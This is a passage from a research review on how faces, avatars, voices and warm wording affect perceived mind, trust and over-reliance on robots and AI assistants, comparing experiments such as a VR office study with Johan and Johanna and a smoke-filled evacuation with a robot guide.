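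The low agency attributed to robots contradicts the larger study. One student argued that a robot has no free will because "he's just programmed". A group discussing free will may attribute less agency to robots than a person who fills in a questionnaire and thinks mainly of what robots can do.

The students also saw more agency and more experience in avatars with a strong personal style. Sunglasses or purple hair suggested that the character had made choices and had a personality. Plain, standard figures reminded them of side characters in a game, who follow along and feel little. This fits poorly with the view that less detail leaves more for users to imagine, because the plain figures left the most room for imagination and the students imagined very little about them. But the students' task was to design characters with more or less mind, so their answers show which features they associate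 with having a mind. Someone who simply meets such an avatar might react differently.

### The results side by side

| Study | Interface levels | Exposure | Sample | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadbent and colleagues | One robot with no face, a silver face or a humanlike face | Three short live meetings | 30 | Agency and experience | Both faces above no face; no reliable difference between the faces |
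| Martini and colleagues | Mechanical head blended into a humanoid, then a human | Still images | 160 and 158 | Ratings of mind | Almost flat, then a steep rise |
| Hietanen and colleagues, described by Dolan | Robots with and without eyes | Still images | 200 | Agency and experience | Eyes raised both |
| *Wall-E vs. Terminator* | 251 robots | Still images | 300 | Agency and experience | Both rose unevenly |
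| Jastrzab and colleagues | A computer, two robots and a woman | Games played in a scanner | 42 | Mainly brain activity | Rose with human-likeness; no reliable difference between the robots |
| Mazerant-Dubois and colleagues | Human, robot, animal and fantasy avatars | Avatars participants made | 213 | Agency and experience | Agency: human and robot highest; experience: human, animal and fantasy similar |
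| Mazerant and colleagues | Avatars designed to have more or less mind | Group discussion | 49 | Agreed position on a chart | Realistic humans high on both, robots low |

The plainest version did not get the highest ratings in any of the robot studies. The studies support the view that giving a machine a face, or eyes, makes people see more mind in it. The results are much less consistent for the step from a moderately human figure to a very human one. Depending on the study, ratings levelled off, dipped, rose steeply or did not reliably differ.

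Hardly any of these comparisons included anything like a text window. The plainest version was usually a robot or a picture of one. Jastrzab and colleagues' computer had no robot body, but people played a game against it, which is very different from talking to a chatbot that asks about their day.

### One language model with several appearances

Few researchers have given the same language model an abstract shape, a stylised character and a realistic human appearance and asked users about its mind. The nearest experiments each lack part of that design. Albrecht and colleagues tested text, voice and moving-avatar versions of a future-self system, but they measured how connected people felt to their own future.

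*The Adaptation Paradox* (2025) describes an experiment in which people talked to OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano with no avatar, with one of seven animal avatars, or with an avatar generated from their own description, such as a wise old owl in reading glasses. All the avatars had the same drawn style, so the experiment did not compare them with a photorealistic person. People in the third group also invented their chatbot's appearance, which could affect how they felt about it regardless of how detailed the avatar was.

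*Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025) compares a virtual human with a voice alone, running each with two AI models. It reports ratings of trust, quality and effectiveness, which can change without any change in perceived mind. Average trust was slightly higher for the voice alone (7.5 out of 10, against 7.05), but individual ratings typically varied by 1.5 points or more around those averages. *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?* (2026) compares text and embodied assistants in virtual reality, for a much narrower task.

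*Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?* (2026) uses simulated users to study how users and assistants attribute minds to each other. Simulated users would be quicker to recruit than people and may help researchers develop better measures, but they cannot establish what people perceive when they see an interface's face.

From their review of children's chatbots, Jayathilake and Ma suspect that making a chatbot look less human may do less than designers hope to stop children treating it as human, because the conversation is what makes it seem human. This is also hard to judge without a direct comparison, which an experiment could provide by giving one model several appearances.

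### Animal, anime and emoji faces

In *Anime, Animal or Animal Crossing?*, Yip and Macdonald (2026) tested stylised faces more systematically but did not measure perceived mind. They used a Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a swinging tail. Their 24 volunteers wore augmented-reality headsets that overlaid a computer-generated face on the robot. The five faces were an animal, a robot, an emoji, an anime character and eyes alone. The researchers combined these with cat noises, humanlike vocal sounds, electronic noises, music, or the nonsense speech from the video game Animal Crossing.

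The volunteers ranked the combinations on how clearly they expressed an emotion, how much empathy they aroused and how well the parts went together. *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (University of Glasgow, 2026) reports that animal faces with animal sounds ranked highly, as did anime faces, which ranked equally well. Faces were better than sounds at conveying emotion and creating a connection. The volunteers said that reading the robot's emotions correctly mattered to them, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred. For example, they found the human sounds easier to read than the animal ones but liked them less.

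Empathy and readable emotion are different from perceived mind, since someone can feel sorry for a battered teddy bear, or see that an emoji is sad, without thinking that either feels anything. The result closest to perceived mind is that some volunteers thought the robot seemed more intelligent with nonsense speech than with the other sounds. Pet owners were more likely to treat the animal-like designs as real pets and the robot-like faces as machines, so the effect of a face depends partly on the viewer. Yip and Macdonald did not include a realistic human face, and the robot could not hold a conversation.

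### Ratings and yes-or-no answers

Two studies of the same machine can seem to conflict because participants rate its mental capacities in one and decide whether it has a mind in the other. Koban and Banks (2023), in *It feels, therefore it is*, reanalysed six studies with a total of 967 participants, all using a humanoid robot called Ray. Participants met Ray or watched videos of it, while a hidden person controlled its behaviour. They then rated 20 of its mental capacities from 1 to 7 and answered yes or no to whether it had a mind.

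In five of the six studies, between 38% and 56% of participants said the robot had a mind. Yet their average ratings for capacities such as feeling happy were between 2.55 and 3.73, below the scale's midpoint of 4. In the study with the 2.55 average, 47% said the robot had a mind. A researcher could truthfully report either that about half the participants thought the robot had a mind or that participants generally doubted it could feel. Surveys about ChatGPT show a similar contrast, with many people saying it has some consciousness but few saying it can feel pain.

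People's ratings were related to their yes-or-no answers, and the link was strongest for ratings of feeling. When the other ratings were equal, each extra point for feeling multiplied the odds of a yes by about 1.76, which would raise a 50% chance of a yes to about 64%. An extra point for perceiving, remembering and acting multiplied the odds by 1.40. Ratings of social and moral capacities made no reliable difference.

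If a face mainly makes a machine seem able to feel, as Gray and Wegner's experiment with Kaspar suggests, it could sway people's yes-or-no answer about whether the machine has a mind, even if it doesn't make the machine seem any better at planning. But Koban and Banks point out that people may instead decide first that the robot has a mind, then raise their ratings of its feelings to match.

### When social presence stands in for mind

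Several of the best-known comparisons of avatars measured social presence, including Nowak and Biocca's, in which a simple face scored higher than a realistic one. Definitions of social presence differ in how close they come to perceived mind. Arora and colleagues include both a feeling of company and an impression that the other party is sentient, but only the impression of sentience is almost the same as perceived mind. A life-size cardboard figure in a dark hallway can make someone feel that they have company, though nobody thinks cardboard has a mind. A letter from a friend plainly comes from a mind, but it may not make the reader feel that the friend is in the room.

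A realistic avatar could therefore raise social presence by giving users somebody to look at, without changing their opinion of the software. Lower social presence is just as ambiguous, because it might mean that the avatar seemed mindless or only that it seemed far away.

The way people encounter a machine also matters. Most of the robot studies used still images, which show what a robot looks like but not how it behaves. The effects of these images may not hold in a conversation, just as the effects in *A Robot by Any Other Frame* did not carry over from a virtual setting to a real one.

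### Changing the avatar, voice and persona together

Commercial products rarely add a face without adding other features too. Hamada and Gu (2026), in *An Experimental Apparatus for Embodied Conversational AI*, give the example of xAI, which in July 2025 added animated 3D characters to the app for its chatbot, Grok. Such a character normally has a name, a voice and a personality as well as a body. If users saw more mind in it than in a plain text chat, any of those features might be the reason. A friendly introduction can also raise ratings by itself, as Chen and colleagues' companion video did.

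Researchers can separate the effects by varying each feature independently. Two appearances, two voices and two personas make eight versions, and comparing them would show how much each feature adds and whether some combinations work especially well or badly. The experiment would need to be larger, because 400 participants would give each version only 50 users.

Hamada and Gu's own solution, a tool called Deskmate, adds an avatar to a commercial voice AI that the participant already uses, such as ChatGPT's voice mode, without changing the voice or the software that writes the replies. The participant shares the sound of the AI's browser tab with Deskmate, which analyses simple properties of the speech, such as its loudness, and moves the avatar's mouth to match. Researchers can randomly assign people to see no avatar, a still one or a moving one. Deskmate hides the avatar while participants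 fill in questionnaires, so that everyone answers on the same screen.

Researchers can also supply their own avatars, so they could compare a simple drawn face with a more detailed figure. They cannot use Deskmate to compare a face with silent text, because every version speaks. The avatar's expressions depend on the sound of the speech and not its meaning, so it might look happy while the AI is offering condolences. If people saw less mind in the AI with an avatar, this mismatch could be the cause. Hamada and Gu have not yet tested Deskmate on users.

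### Total and direct effects

Deskmate uses the same AI for everyone, but the conversations differ, since people may tell a face more about themselves and get more personal replies. The avatar's total effect includes the effect of these changes in the conversation. Its direct effect is what it would add if the conversation stayed the same. In an invented example, a moving avatar raises perceived mind by 0.5 points in total, with 0.2 from the face itself and 0.3 from the more personal conversation.

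Hamada and Gu warn against estimating the direct effect by comparing only conversations that turned out equally personal, because this destroys the comparability that random assignment created. Suppose half the people with an avatar discuss something personal, but only a fifth of those without one do. That fifth are probably unusually willing to confide in a machine, and they may see more mind in any AI. A researcher who compared them with the more ordinary group that had an avatar could wrongly conclude that the face adds nothing.

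The reliable way to measure the direct effect is to fix the words in advance, for example by playing everyone the same recording. But a recording cannot respond to the listener, and responsiveness is one of the main reasons a chatbot seems to have a mind. The direct effect shows whether a face in itself suggests a mind, but the total effect is more useful to a company choosing an avatar, since its customers will talk about whatever they like.

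### How many people a comparison needs

An experiment needs many more people to detect a small difference than a large one. Researchers usually standardise a difference by dividing the gap between two averages by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual ratings spread. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, a standardised difference of 0.5 is 0.75 points, and one of 0.2 is 0.3 points.

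For two separate groups of equal size, the number needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the standardised difference. The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size if it exists. A difference of 0.5 needs about 63 people per group. A difference of 0.2 needs about 392.

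By the same formula, the future-self experiment, with 23 people in each group, could reliably detect only standardised differences of about 0.8 or more. Xu and colleagues' average correlation between appearance and social presence, 0.07 to 0.08, corresponds to a standardised difference of roughly 0.15. If appearance has a similar effect on perceived mind, an experiment would need 600 to 800 people per group to detect it. Broadbent and colleagues could use just 30 people because each one met every version of the robot, which removes differences between people from the comparison.

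Studies that ask yes-or-no questions need even more people than those that use ratings. If a face raised ratings of feeling by half a point, with a standard deviation of 1.6 points, about 160 people per group would be enough to detect the difference. If the face changed yes-or-no answers in line with the association that Koban and Banks found, the share saying yes would rise from 50% to about 57%, and detecting that would take nearly 800 people per group.

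The mismatch view needs the most participants to test, because it predicts that the effect of a realistic face depends on how well the face behaves. Researchers would need four groups, showing a simple or a realistic face with either good or clumsy animation. They would then have to compare the effect of realism under good animation with its effect under clumsy animation, and each estimate has its own error. If the effect were 0.2 larger with good animation, detecting that difference would take about 785 people per group, or 3,140 in total, roughly ten times as many as in the largest study in the table.

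## Whether a more human interface earns more trust

A user might decide that a lifelike female avatar has no mind and still trust it more than a text window. Its professional manner could make it seem competent, and its steady gaze could make it seem sincere. Other users might find it slightly dishonest because its appearance suggests a person who isn't there.

Xu and colleagues found that social cues raised trust a little on average, but that average covers very different machines and tasks. A recent experiment tested something much closer to the choice between a text window and a lifelike figure.

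### One assistant in three forms

In October 2026, researchers from the University of Limerick, SKEMA Business School and the University of Zurich published an experiment in which 189 knowledge workers did office tasks in virtual reality. Each person worked with three assistants that ran on the same language model: a text chat window, a faceless desk robot that did not move (Landymore, 2026, *There's Even a Pay Gap Between Male and Female AI Agents*), and a human figure who sat beside the participant. The human figure was a man called Johan for 93 people and a woman called Johanna for the other 96 (Loupia, 2026, *Une IA présentée comme une femme reçoit 10 % d'argent en moins*).

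Participants rated how much they trusted each assistant and how much credit it deserved for the work. They also divided real money between themselves and the assistants. A Chinese news report, IT之家's *研究：人类更喜好拟人形象AI智能体，但也存在“性别”偏见* (2026), describes the assistants' share as resources for their further development.

The human figures got more trust, credit and money than the text window or the robot. Those two scored about the same on trust and credit, so a body on the desk apparently raised trust only when it looked like a person. Martini and colleagues found a similar pattern for perceived mind with blended faces.

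The result is good evidence that a human figure can earn more trust than a text window running the same model, but weaker evidence about which part of the figure matters. Johan and Johanna had names, faces, clothes and a seat next to the participant, and IBTimes UK's *AI Gender Pay Gap Exposed as Female-Looking Agent Is Paid 10.25% Less* (2026) lists voices among the features that influenced people. Any one of these could have raised trust on its own. Every participant also met all three assistants and could compare them, so an office worker who only sees the text window may still trust it.

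### Equal trust and unequal pay

Participants, both men and women, paid Johanna less than Johan for the same work. The reported gap of 10.25% is probably a share of the total they could give, not of Johan's pay. According to Loupia, participants had 4 Swiss francs to share with their assistant and gave Johanna 42 centimes less on average. If 42 centimes were 10.25% of Johan's pay, he would have averaged about 4.10 francs, more than the total available. The gap relative to Johan's pay must therefore be larger. If he received 2 francs, for example, Johanna received 21% less.

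News reports disagree about whether trust also varied by gender. Euronews' *Female AI agents would get paid 10% less than male ones* (2026) says people tend to trust male-presenting agents more. But the paper, as quoted in Tilo's *Female AI agents would get paid less than male ones, study finds* (2026), reports "no significant differences in trust and credit" between the two figures. A small difference could still exist, because by the sample-size formula given earlier, groups of 93 and 96 can reliably detect only a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations or more.

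Participants also rated Johanna as less human-like than Johan. The lower rating could reflect the same prejudice, or it could be a separate reason she was paid less, since the more human-like assistants generally earned more. It could also be an accident of design, because the study used only one male and one female figure. If Johanna's face was a little stiffer or her voice a little flatter, participants may have responded to that rather than to her gender. Testing several male and several female figures, matched beforehand for realism, would separate these explanations.

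In interviews, most participants did not think the assistant's gender had affected their judgment. They spoke in favour of fairness and, Tilo reports, said they had no preference for female or male attributes. But IT之家 reports that participants preferred Johanna's appearance for an assistant. Both accounts are hard to reconcile with the lower pay, which is a reason to be careful with studies that only ask people which interface they would choose.

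The pay gap also shows that reward is a poor measure of trust, since people gave Johanna less money without reliably trusting her less. Someone dividing four francs may be thinking about who did the work, what is fair, or how awkward it would feel to give nothing to the person sitting next to them.

### Closeness and worthlessness

A smaller study used the same kinds of assistant and asked office workers how they felt about them. In *When AI Gets Personal*, Anand van Zelderen, Sinuo Wu, Gergely Koszo and Jochen Menges observed and interviewed 20 employees of Swiss companies, who wore headsets and brainstormed improvements to their organisations' procedures. The text chatbot was a version of ChatGPT-3.5 that answered in at most 25 words. The desk robot answered aloud, as did Johan and Johanna, who introduced themselves first.

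People treated the human figures much more like colleagues, turning towards them, greeting them with a "hello" or a wave, and saying "please" and "thank you" more often. With the robot they mostly stared at the screen and gave orders such as "explain". One participant gave the robot short, exact instructions because it looked like a machine, but felt able to talk to Johanna, a human figure, as if to a colleague, and expected her to work out what was meant. The robot had similar technical abilities, so the difference came from what people expected based on appearance.

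Several participants described a sense of closeness or comfort, which van Zelderen and colleagues call relational assurance. One contrasted ChatGPT, "a server in California", with an assistant sitting beside them. Another found the human figures more trustworthy because machines had been less intelligent than people for most of this participant's life, so talking to somebody felt as if there was "much more behind it". The three-factor theory would explain this in much the same way.

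But participants did not trust the assistants completely. They thought the assistants were giving their best available answers, yet said they would double-check those answers if they had more time. Some added that they would do the same with a human colleague's answers.

The human figures also disappointed people in ways the robot did not. Johanna looked at her laptop while one participant was talking, which gave an "I don't care" impression. Other participants felt the lack of gestures and facial expressions, or grew impatient when a reply was slow. One was more frustrated with Johan than with the robot, "probably because of my expectation". These remarks support the narrower version of the mismatch view. Menges, quoted in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Humanlike AI in the workplace* (2025), cautions that faster and more capable systems may soon remove such mismatches.

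Some people preferred text, which can be more convenient even if it is less companionable. They could scan it for what they needed, copy it into their answers and use it as they already used ChatGPT.

Besides this closeness, van Zelderen and colleagues found what they call perceived worthlessness. Many participants copied the assistant's suggestions without much thought and then wondered why anyone needed them. Some felt worse about themselves when the assistant's answers were better. "I felt useless. I felt uninvolved", one said. Another was relieved to leave the thinking to the assistant but found the work less fulfilling.

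Cambridge Judge Business School links these feelings particularly to humanlike assistants, but the study itself ties them to heavy reliance on AI agents in general. The participant who felt useless was complaining about questions one could "feed straight to the robot". The assistant's competence is a more likely cause than its humanlike design, since a text window that does someone's job well could make them feel just as replaceable. The study had only 20 participants, used brief sessions and didn't measure how strongly each assistant produced the feeling, so it can show that closeness and worthlessness occur together but not how often either occurs.

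### Social robots and industrial robots

A human appearance may help in some jobs but not others. In 2021, Eileen Roesler, Dietrich Manzey and Linda Onnasch published a meta-analysis of humanlike design in robots, combining 187 results from 78 studies with about 6,000 participants. The results covered people's perceptions of the robots, their attitudes and feelings towards them, and their behaviour with them. Overall, human features had a positive effect.

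Roesler and colleagues found no positive effect on some of the more specific outcomes, namely perceived safety, empathy and task performance. A robot can evidently become more appealing without making people feel safer beside it, which matters here because perceived safety is closely related to trust. The lack of an effect on empathy is more surprising, given how strongly a face can suggest feeling.

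Human features consistently helped when the interaction was social, as with a companion or a conversational robot, but their benefit was inconsistent in other fields. In an industrial setting, people need to know where a robot arm will move next, and eyes or a name do little to help them predict this.

In an experiment also from 2021, Onnasch and Clara Hildebrandt had people work with a collaborative industrial robot, either with or without a humanlike design. People trusted the humanlike version no more than the other and rated it as less reliable. It also drew their attention away from the parts of the workspace that mattered for the task, which could be dangerous beside a moving arm.

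The Limerick assistants did office work, but the work was mostly conversation, so they probably belong nearer the social end. An AI that checks invoices or monitors a power station would be nearer the industrial end, even if it used the same language model. A face that makes brainstorming more pleasant might add nothing useful there. However, Roesler and colleagues studied robots, and the same boundary may not hold for avatars on a screen.

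### A car called Iris

An interface can earn more trust without looking human. In 2014, Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator. One group drove a normal car. Another rode in a car that controlled its own steering and speed. The third rode in the same self-driving car, but with a name (Iris), a gender (female) and a voice.

People trusted the car more as it gained humanlike features. In questionnaires, those in the car called Iris reported the most trust, followed by those in the unnamed self-driving car and then those in the normal car. Every simulated drive included an unavoidable collision caused by another vehicle, during which Waytz, Heafner and Epley measured changes in heart rate and recorded how startled people looked. These measures also indicated more trust in Iris. Afterwards, people blamed Iris less for the collision than they blamed the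 unnamed self-driving car.

Iris had a name, a gender and a voice, but no face. The experiment therefore supports the view that human detail increases trust, but counts against the idea that trust depends on seeing a person. The researchers added all three features at once, so the voice may account for most of the increase. Hearing a car explain what it is about to do could reassure a passenger even if it sounded nothing like a person.

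The kind of mind people perceived in Iris also matters. They were asked how smart the car was and how well it could sense its surroundings, anticipate events and plan a route. These questions are mostly about agency, and a passenger has an obvious reason to trust a car that plans well. People were not asked whether Iris could feel happiness or pain, and a passenger may well not want a car that can panic.

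### Intelligence and feeling

Clara Colombatto, Jonathan Birch and Stephen Fleming separated the two kinds of attribution in a 2025 experiment on language models. They asked 410 people how capable a model was of consciousness and various other mental states. The participants then made a series of decisions and could revise each one after seeing the model's advice. The researchers measured trust by how much people changed their answers towards the advice, so the measure did not depend on what participants said about their trust.

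Colombatto and colleagues found that people who attributed more intelligence to the model, meaning capacities such as reasoning and planning, took its advice much more often, while those who attributed more experience to it took its advice slightly less. They also found strong evidence against a positive link between seeing a model as conscious and following its advice.

This fits what people want from an adviser, since good memory and sound reasoning are reasons to listen to someone's answer and a tendency to get upset isn't. It also complicates the usual worry that a lifelike face will make people believe whatever the system tells them. If a face mainly makes a machine seem able to feel, as the Kaspar experiment suggested, it might not affect trust in the machine's answers, or might even lower it. Fluent, well-reasoned text would influence trust more, because it is what makes the system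 seem intelligent.

That inference goes beyond the experiment, which did not vary the model's appearance. Colombatto and colleagues compared people who already held different opinions and could also differ in other ways. For example, someone who knows little about language models may credit them with emotions and also be wary of computers. Taking advice is also only one part of trust. A user might ignore an affectionate chatbot's view on mortgages but still trust it with a secret because it seems to care.

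The Limerick result is consistent with this. Johan and Johanna may have earned more trust because they seemed more capable, as the participant who sensed "much more behind" the human figures implied. Researchers could test this by having people rate intelligence and feeling separately for each appearance, then checking which rating rises with trust.

In a Singapore study of 140 older adults, participants who saw a chatbot as more human intended to use it less. This correlation reflects differences between the participants, because everyone saw the same avatar. The study therefore cannot show whether older people would be more willing to use a chatbot with a cartoon avatar or none at all.

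There are several possible reasons for the result. Some participants may have disliked the idea of a machine replacing a person, and disliked it more the more human the machine seemed. Or people uneasy with technology may have both misjudged how human the chatbot was and planned to avoid it. Intending to use a system is also different from trusting it, since a woman with plenty of friends might fully trust a chatbot and have no wish to talk to it.

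### What a particular identity brings with it

A realistic avatar has to look like somebody, and users respond to who that is as well as to how human it looks. Lisa DeBruine showed in 2002 that even a slight resemblance to a person's own face can increase their trust. Participants played a game in which they could trust another player, shown in a photograph, with a decision about money. They did so more often when DeBruine had blended their own face into the photograph, but the resemblance did not make them less likely to betray a partner who had trusted them.

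The players thought they were dealing with people, so an AI with a similar face might have a weaker effect. But a company with a photograph of the user or a relative could easily blend some of that person's features into its assistant's face, without making the software any more reliable. It could not do this with an interface that has no face, such as a text window or a pulsing circle.

Gender is the identity cue that researchers have studied most in this context, and a voice or a single word can convey it. Clifford Nass, Youngme Moon and Nancy Green reported in 1997 that, even when the content was the same, people took an evaluation more seriously from a computer with a male voice and thought a computer with a female voice knew more about love and relationships.

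More recent research shows that such stereotypes do not simply favour one gender. Trinity College Dublin's *Humans bring gender bias to their interactions with AI* describes a study in which 402 people played a prisoner's dilemma with partners labelled as human or AI, and also by gender. Both players do fairly well if they cooperate, but each can gain by defecting, so a player's choice depends partly on what she expects the other to do. She may defect to exploit a partner she expects to cooperate, or because she distrusts her partner and expects them to defect.

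Participants exploited AI partners labelled female more than those labelled male, and distrusted those labelled male more, as people do with human partners. The female label led people to expect cooperation, which is a form of trust, and then to take advantage of it. Asking which gender people trust more may therefore miss how they act on that trust. Johanna's lower pay could have a similar explanation. Participants may have thought well enough of her work but felt less obliged to reward it, though the Limerick experiment did not test this.

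Whether a system gives people what they want can matter more than its gender or human-likeness. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* (2025) reports randomised trials in which teams of three worked under a human or AI manager presented as male, female or of unspecified gender. At first, people showed no strong preference for any type of manager. After the manager chose one team member for an award, winners rated the manager as more trustworthy, competent and fair, while those who had not won rated the manager lower. Winners were especially positive about male managers, and those who had not won were especially harsh about female managers, above all when the manager was an AI.

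Every assistant in the Limerick experiment was there to help, so nobody had a reason to resent Johanna. An assistant in a bank or a benefits office also has to refuse people. A female avatar that people trust as much as a male one when it helps them might lose more of that trust than the male one would after first refusing them.

Removing the avatar would not necessarily remove the stereotype. *Gender Bias in Perception of Human Managers Extends to AI Managers* cites research in which people assigned genders to AI systems with no explicit gender, based on the style of the language, the voice or the job. They were more likely to see ChatGPT as male than as female. Users of plain interfaces therefore do fill in some missing details, as the imagination view holds, and they seem to rely on much the same assumptions they would bring to a stranger. A designer can see and change an avatar's gender,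 but would have to ask users which gender they imagine for a text window.

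## Whether appearance makes people rely on AI when it is wrong

The Limerick participants trusted the human figures more than the text window, but that doesn't mean their trust was excessive. To measure overtrust, researchers need to know when the system was wrong, or how much risk people really ran by following it.

### Counting the wrong answers people accept

In an invented example, two groups answer the same 100 questions using the same AI through different interfaces. The AI is right on 80 questions. On each question, users either accept the AI's answer or ignore it and work out their own. Their own answers are right half the time and sometimes match the AI's.

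| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted, out of 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted, out of 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Questions users worked out themselves | 8 | 30 |
| Of these, right | 4 | 15 |
| Final score | 80 | 79 |

Users of interface A accept 80% of the wrong answers and users of interface B only 30%, yet their final scores are almost equal because interface B's users also ignore more good advice. If the AI were right on only 60 questions and users accepted correct and wrong answers at the same rates, interface A's users would score 62.5 and interface B's 68. When an AI is fairly accurate, final scores can therefore fail to show how badly users cope with its mistakes.

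*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports something similar from a real experiment in which the AI's advice was right 75% of the time. Some people saw only its overall advice, while others also saw separate advice for each type of data, along with explanations. People with the richer interface rightly followed or rightly overrode the AI in 66.9% of decisions, compared with 61.8% for those with the plainer one. But they overrode only 35.4% of the wrong advice, compared with 43.8%. They were no better at telling good advice from bad. They did better overall because they followed more of both, and most of the advice was good.

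That interface gave more information but was no more human, so the result is not evidence about the effect of faces. It does show why an experiment on faces should report results for the two kinds of advice separately.

### A robot guide in a smoke-filled corridor

People can overtrust a robot that has no human face. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), volunteers followed a brightly coloured robot to a conference room, where they filled in a survey. The robot had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. With some volunteers, it first went into the wrong room and circled twice.

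Once the door was closed, the researchers filled the corridor with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Volunteers who opened the door saw the robot, now lit in red, pointing its white "arms" towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs.

All 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, even though half had seen it perform badly a few minutes earlier. News reports usually give a total of 42 volunteers, which includes people in variations of the experiment. Robinette told R&D World that 37 of the 42 followed the robot, two waited beside it for further instructions and three left through the marked exit. The five who did not follow it must have been in the variations.

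In one variation of the experiment in Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, the robot directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture, and some still followed it. This is the clearest case of overtrust because the direction was obviously bad. In the main experiment, the robot pointed to an exit, so following it might have got people out, though it was unwise after the robot's earlier mistakes.

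The researchers suggest that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Its label may have added to its authority by giving it an official role, much as telling users to treat ELIZA as a psychiatrist gave that program one. Most volunteers were college students, so other groups might behave differently. In The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, Robinette says the team had expected some people, but not all, to trust the robot. In earlier simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes.

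Robinette and colleagues did not test a more humanlike robot. Doing so in their main experiment could not have shown that a face makes overtrust worse, because everyone already followed the faceless robot.

### Trust in an adviser that gets worse

A human appearance might matter more after people have noticed mistakes. De Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016), in *Almost human*, ran three experiments in which a computer, an avatar or a human gave people advice that gradually became less reliable. People's trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike, and the difference was larger when there was more uncertainty. When the advisers tried to repair trust as a person might, the differences largely disappeared. A computer that responds to its mistakes in a human way may therefore keep people's trust about as well as an avatar.

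De Visser and colleagues call this "trust resilience", and it is sometimes good. For example, a driver who stops using an excellent navigation app after one wrong turn would benefit from more trust resilience. In these experiments, however, the advice kept getting worse, so people who kept trusting it were increasingly likely to be misled.

The effect may not be reliable. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tested the idea again with 60 people, who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, participants guessed alone, received a recommendation from a human, a robot, a smart speaker or a computer, rated their trust and then made a final choice. The accuracy of the recommendations fell in stages from 100% to zero. Trust declined differently for the four advisers, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that it was resilient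 for any of them. Because the sample was small and the task was different, these results don't rule out the original effect, but they make it less certain.

*Humanizing Machines* (2025), a review of humanlike design in language models, cites research in which humanlike features raised people's expectations, so a single failure left them angrier and less satisfied. This is the mismatch view applied to mistakes. The finding doesn't necessarily contradict de Visser and colleagues, because a sudden failure is easier to notice than a slow decline, and an angry customer may still believe the next answer.

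### Voice and the word "I"

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a voice makes a chatbot's answers more believable. In the experiment, 2,165 American adults put 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking to a simulated language model. Everyone saw the answers as text, and about half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. Each answer began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

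People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more humanlike, but by less than one point on a 25-point scale. The voice did not reliably change how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought it would be to rely on a wrong answer, or whether they said they would check the information elsewhere.

The word "I" made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but it made career advice seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that people hear "I" as coming from an expert when the topic is medication, but from someone with an opinion when it is careers. "I" did not make the system seem more humanlike, whereas first-person text had a large effect on perceived mind in Li's advertisements. One possible reason is that "I" appeared only in the opening phrase, which people may have learned to skip.

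This experiment shows that a voice can make people believe answers more, but it does not show that a voice makes them believe wrong answers more, because the researchers did not compare correct answers with incorrect ones. If the answers were correct, the people who heard the voice may have judged them more accurately.

The voice's effect does not seem to depend much on age. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) re-examined 1,485 of the same participants in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, rated the answers as less accurate than older people did, but the voice raised ratings by a similar amount in every age group. Because the participants are the same, this does not independently confirm the original result.

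### Whether a warmer voice changes decisions

People may believe an answer slightly more without changing what they do. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) looked at decisions directly. The 81 participants read eight short descriptions of patients and chose one of three diagnoses for each. They then heard a recommendation that agreed or disagreed with their choice, and chose again. The voice was expressive for half the cases, with audible breaths and hesitations, and flat and mechanical for the other half. The wording for any given diagnosis was the same in both voices.

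People changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time when the AI disagreed with them and 1.2% of the time when it agreed. The type of voice did not reliably affect either rate or people's confidence. Yet people rated the expressive voice as warmer, more humanlike and more trustworthy. Competence was the only rated quality on which the two voices did not reliably differ.

That exception fits Colombatto and colleagues' finding that people take advice from a model they consider intelligent, whether or not they think it can feel. A voice may have to sound more knowledgeable, not just friendlier, to change people's minds. But people found both voices fairly artificial, so a more natural voice could still have an effect. The estimate for changed diagnoses was also too imprecise to rule out a sizeable difference.

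Röthlingshöfer and colleagues did not score diagnoses as correct or incorrect. A person who switched might have given up a right answer or a wrong one, so the 45.7% figure measures reliance but not overtrust.

### Friendly wording and wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) controlled when a chatbot was wrong. They gave 199 people six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which single man-eating animal has killed the most people. The chatbot answered three correctly and three incorrectly. Its style was neutral for some participants and warm for others, with emojis, "Amazing question!" at the start and an offer to explore the topic further at the end. The answers otherwise had the same content, and everyone could search the web.

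People agreed with the warm chatbot's wrong answers more often. With the other measured factors equal, warmth roughly doubled the odds of agreement, which would raise a 50% chance to about 67%. This text-only result is one of the few here that directly show a humanlike feature increasing acceptance of wrong answers.

However, the warm style did not significantly reduce the number of questions people got right when the chatbot was wrong. Each question had four options, so some of the people who followed the warm chatbot to a wrong answer may otherwise have chosen a different wrong answer. Warmth also seemed to increase agreement with correct answers by a similar amount, though that result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.057). If both effects are real, warmth made people more willing to follow the chatbot whether it was right or wrong, like the users of interface A.

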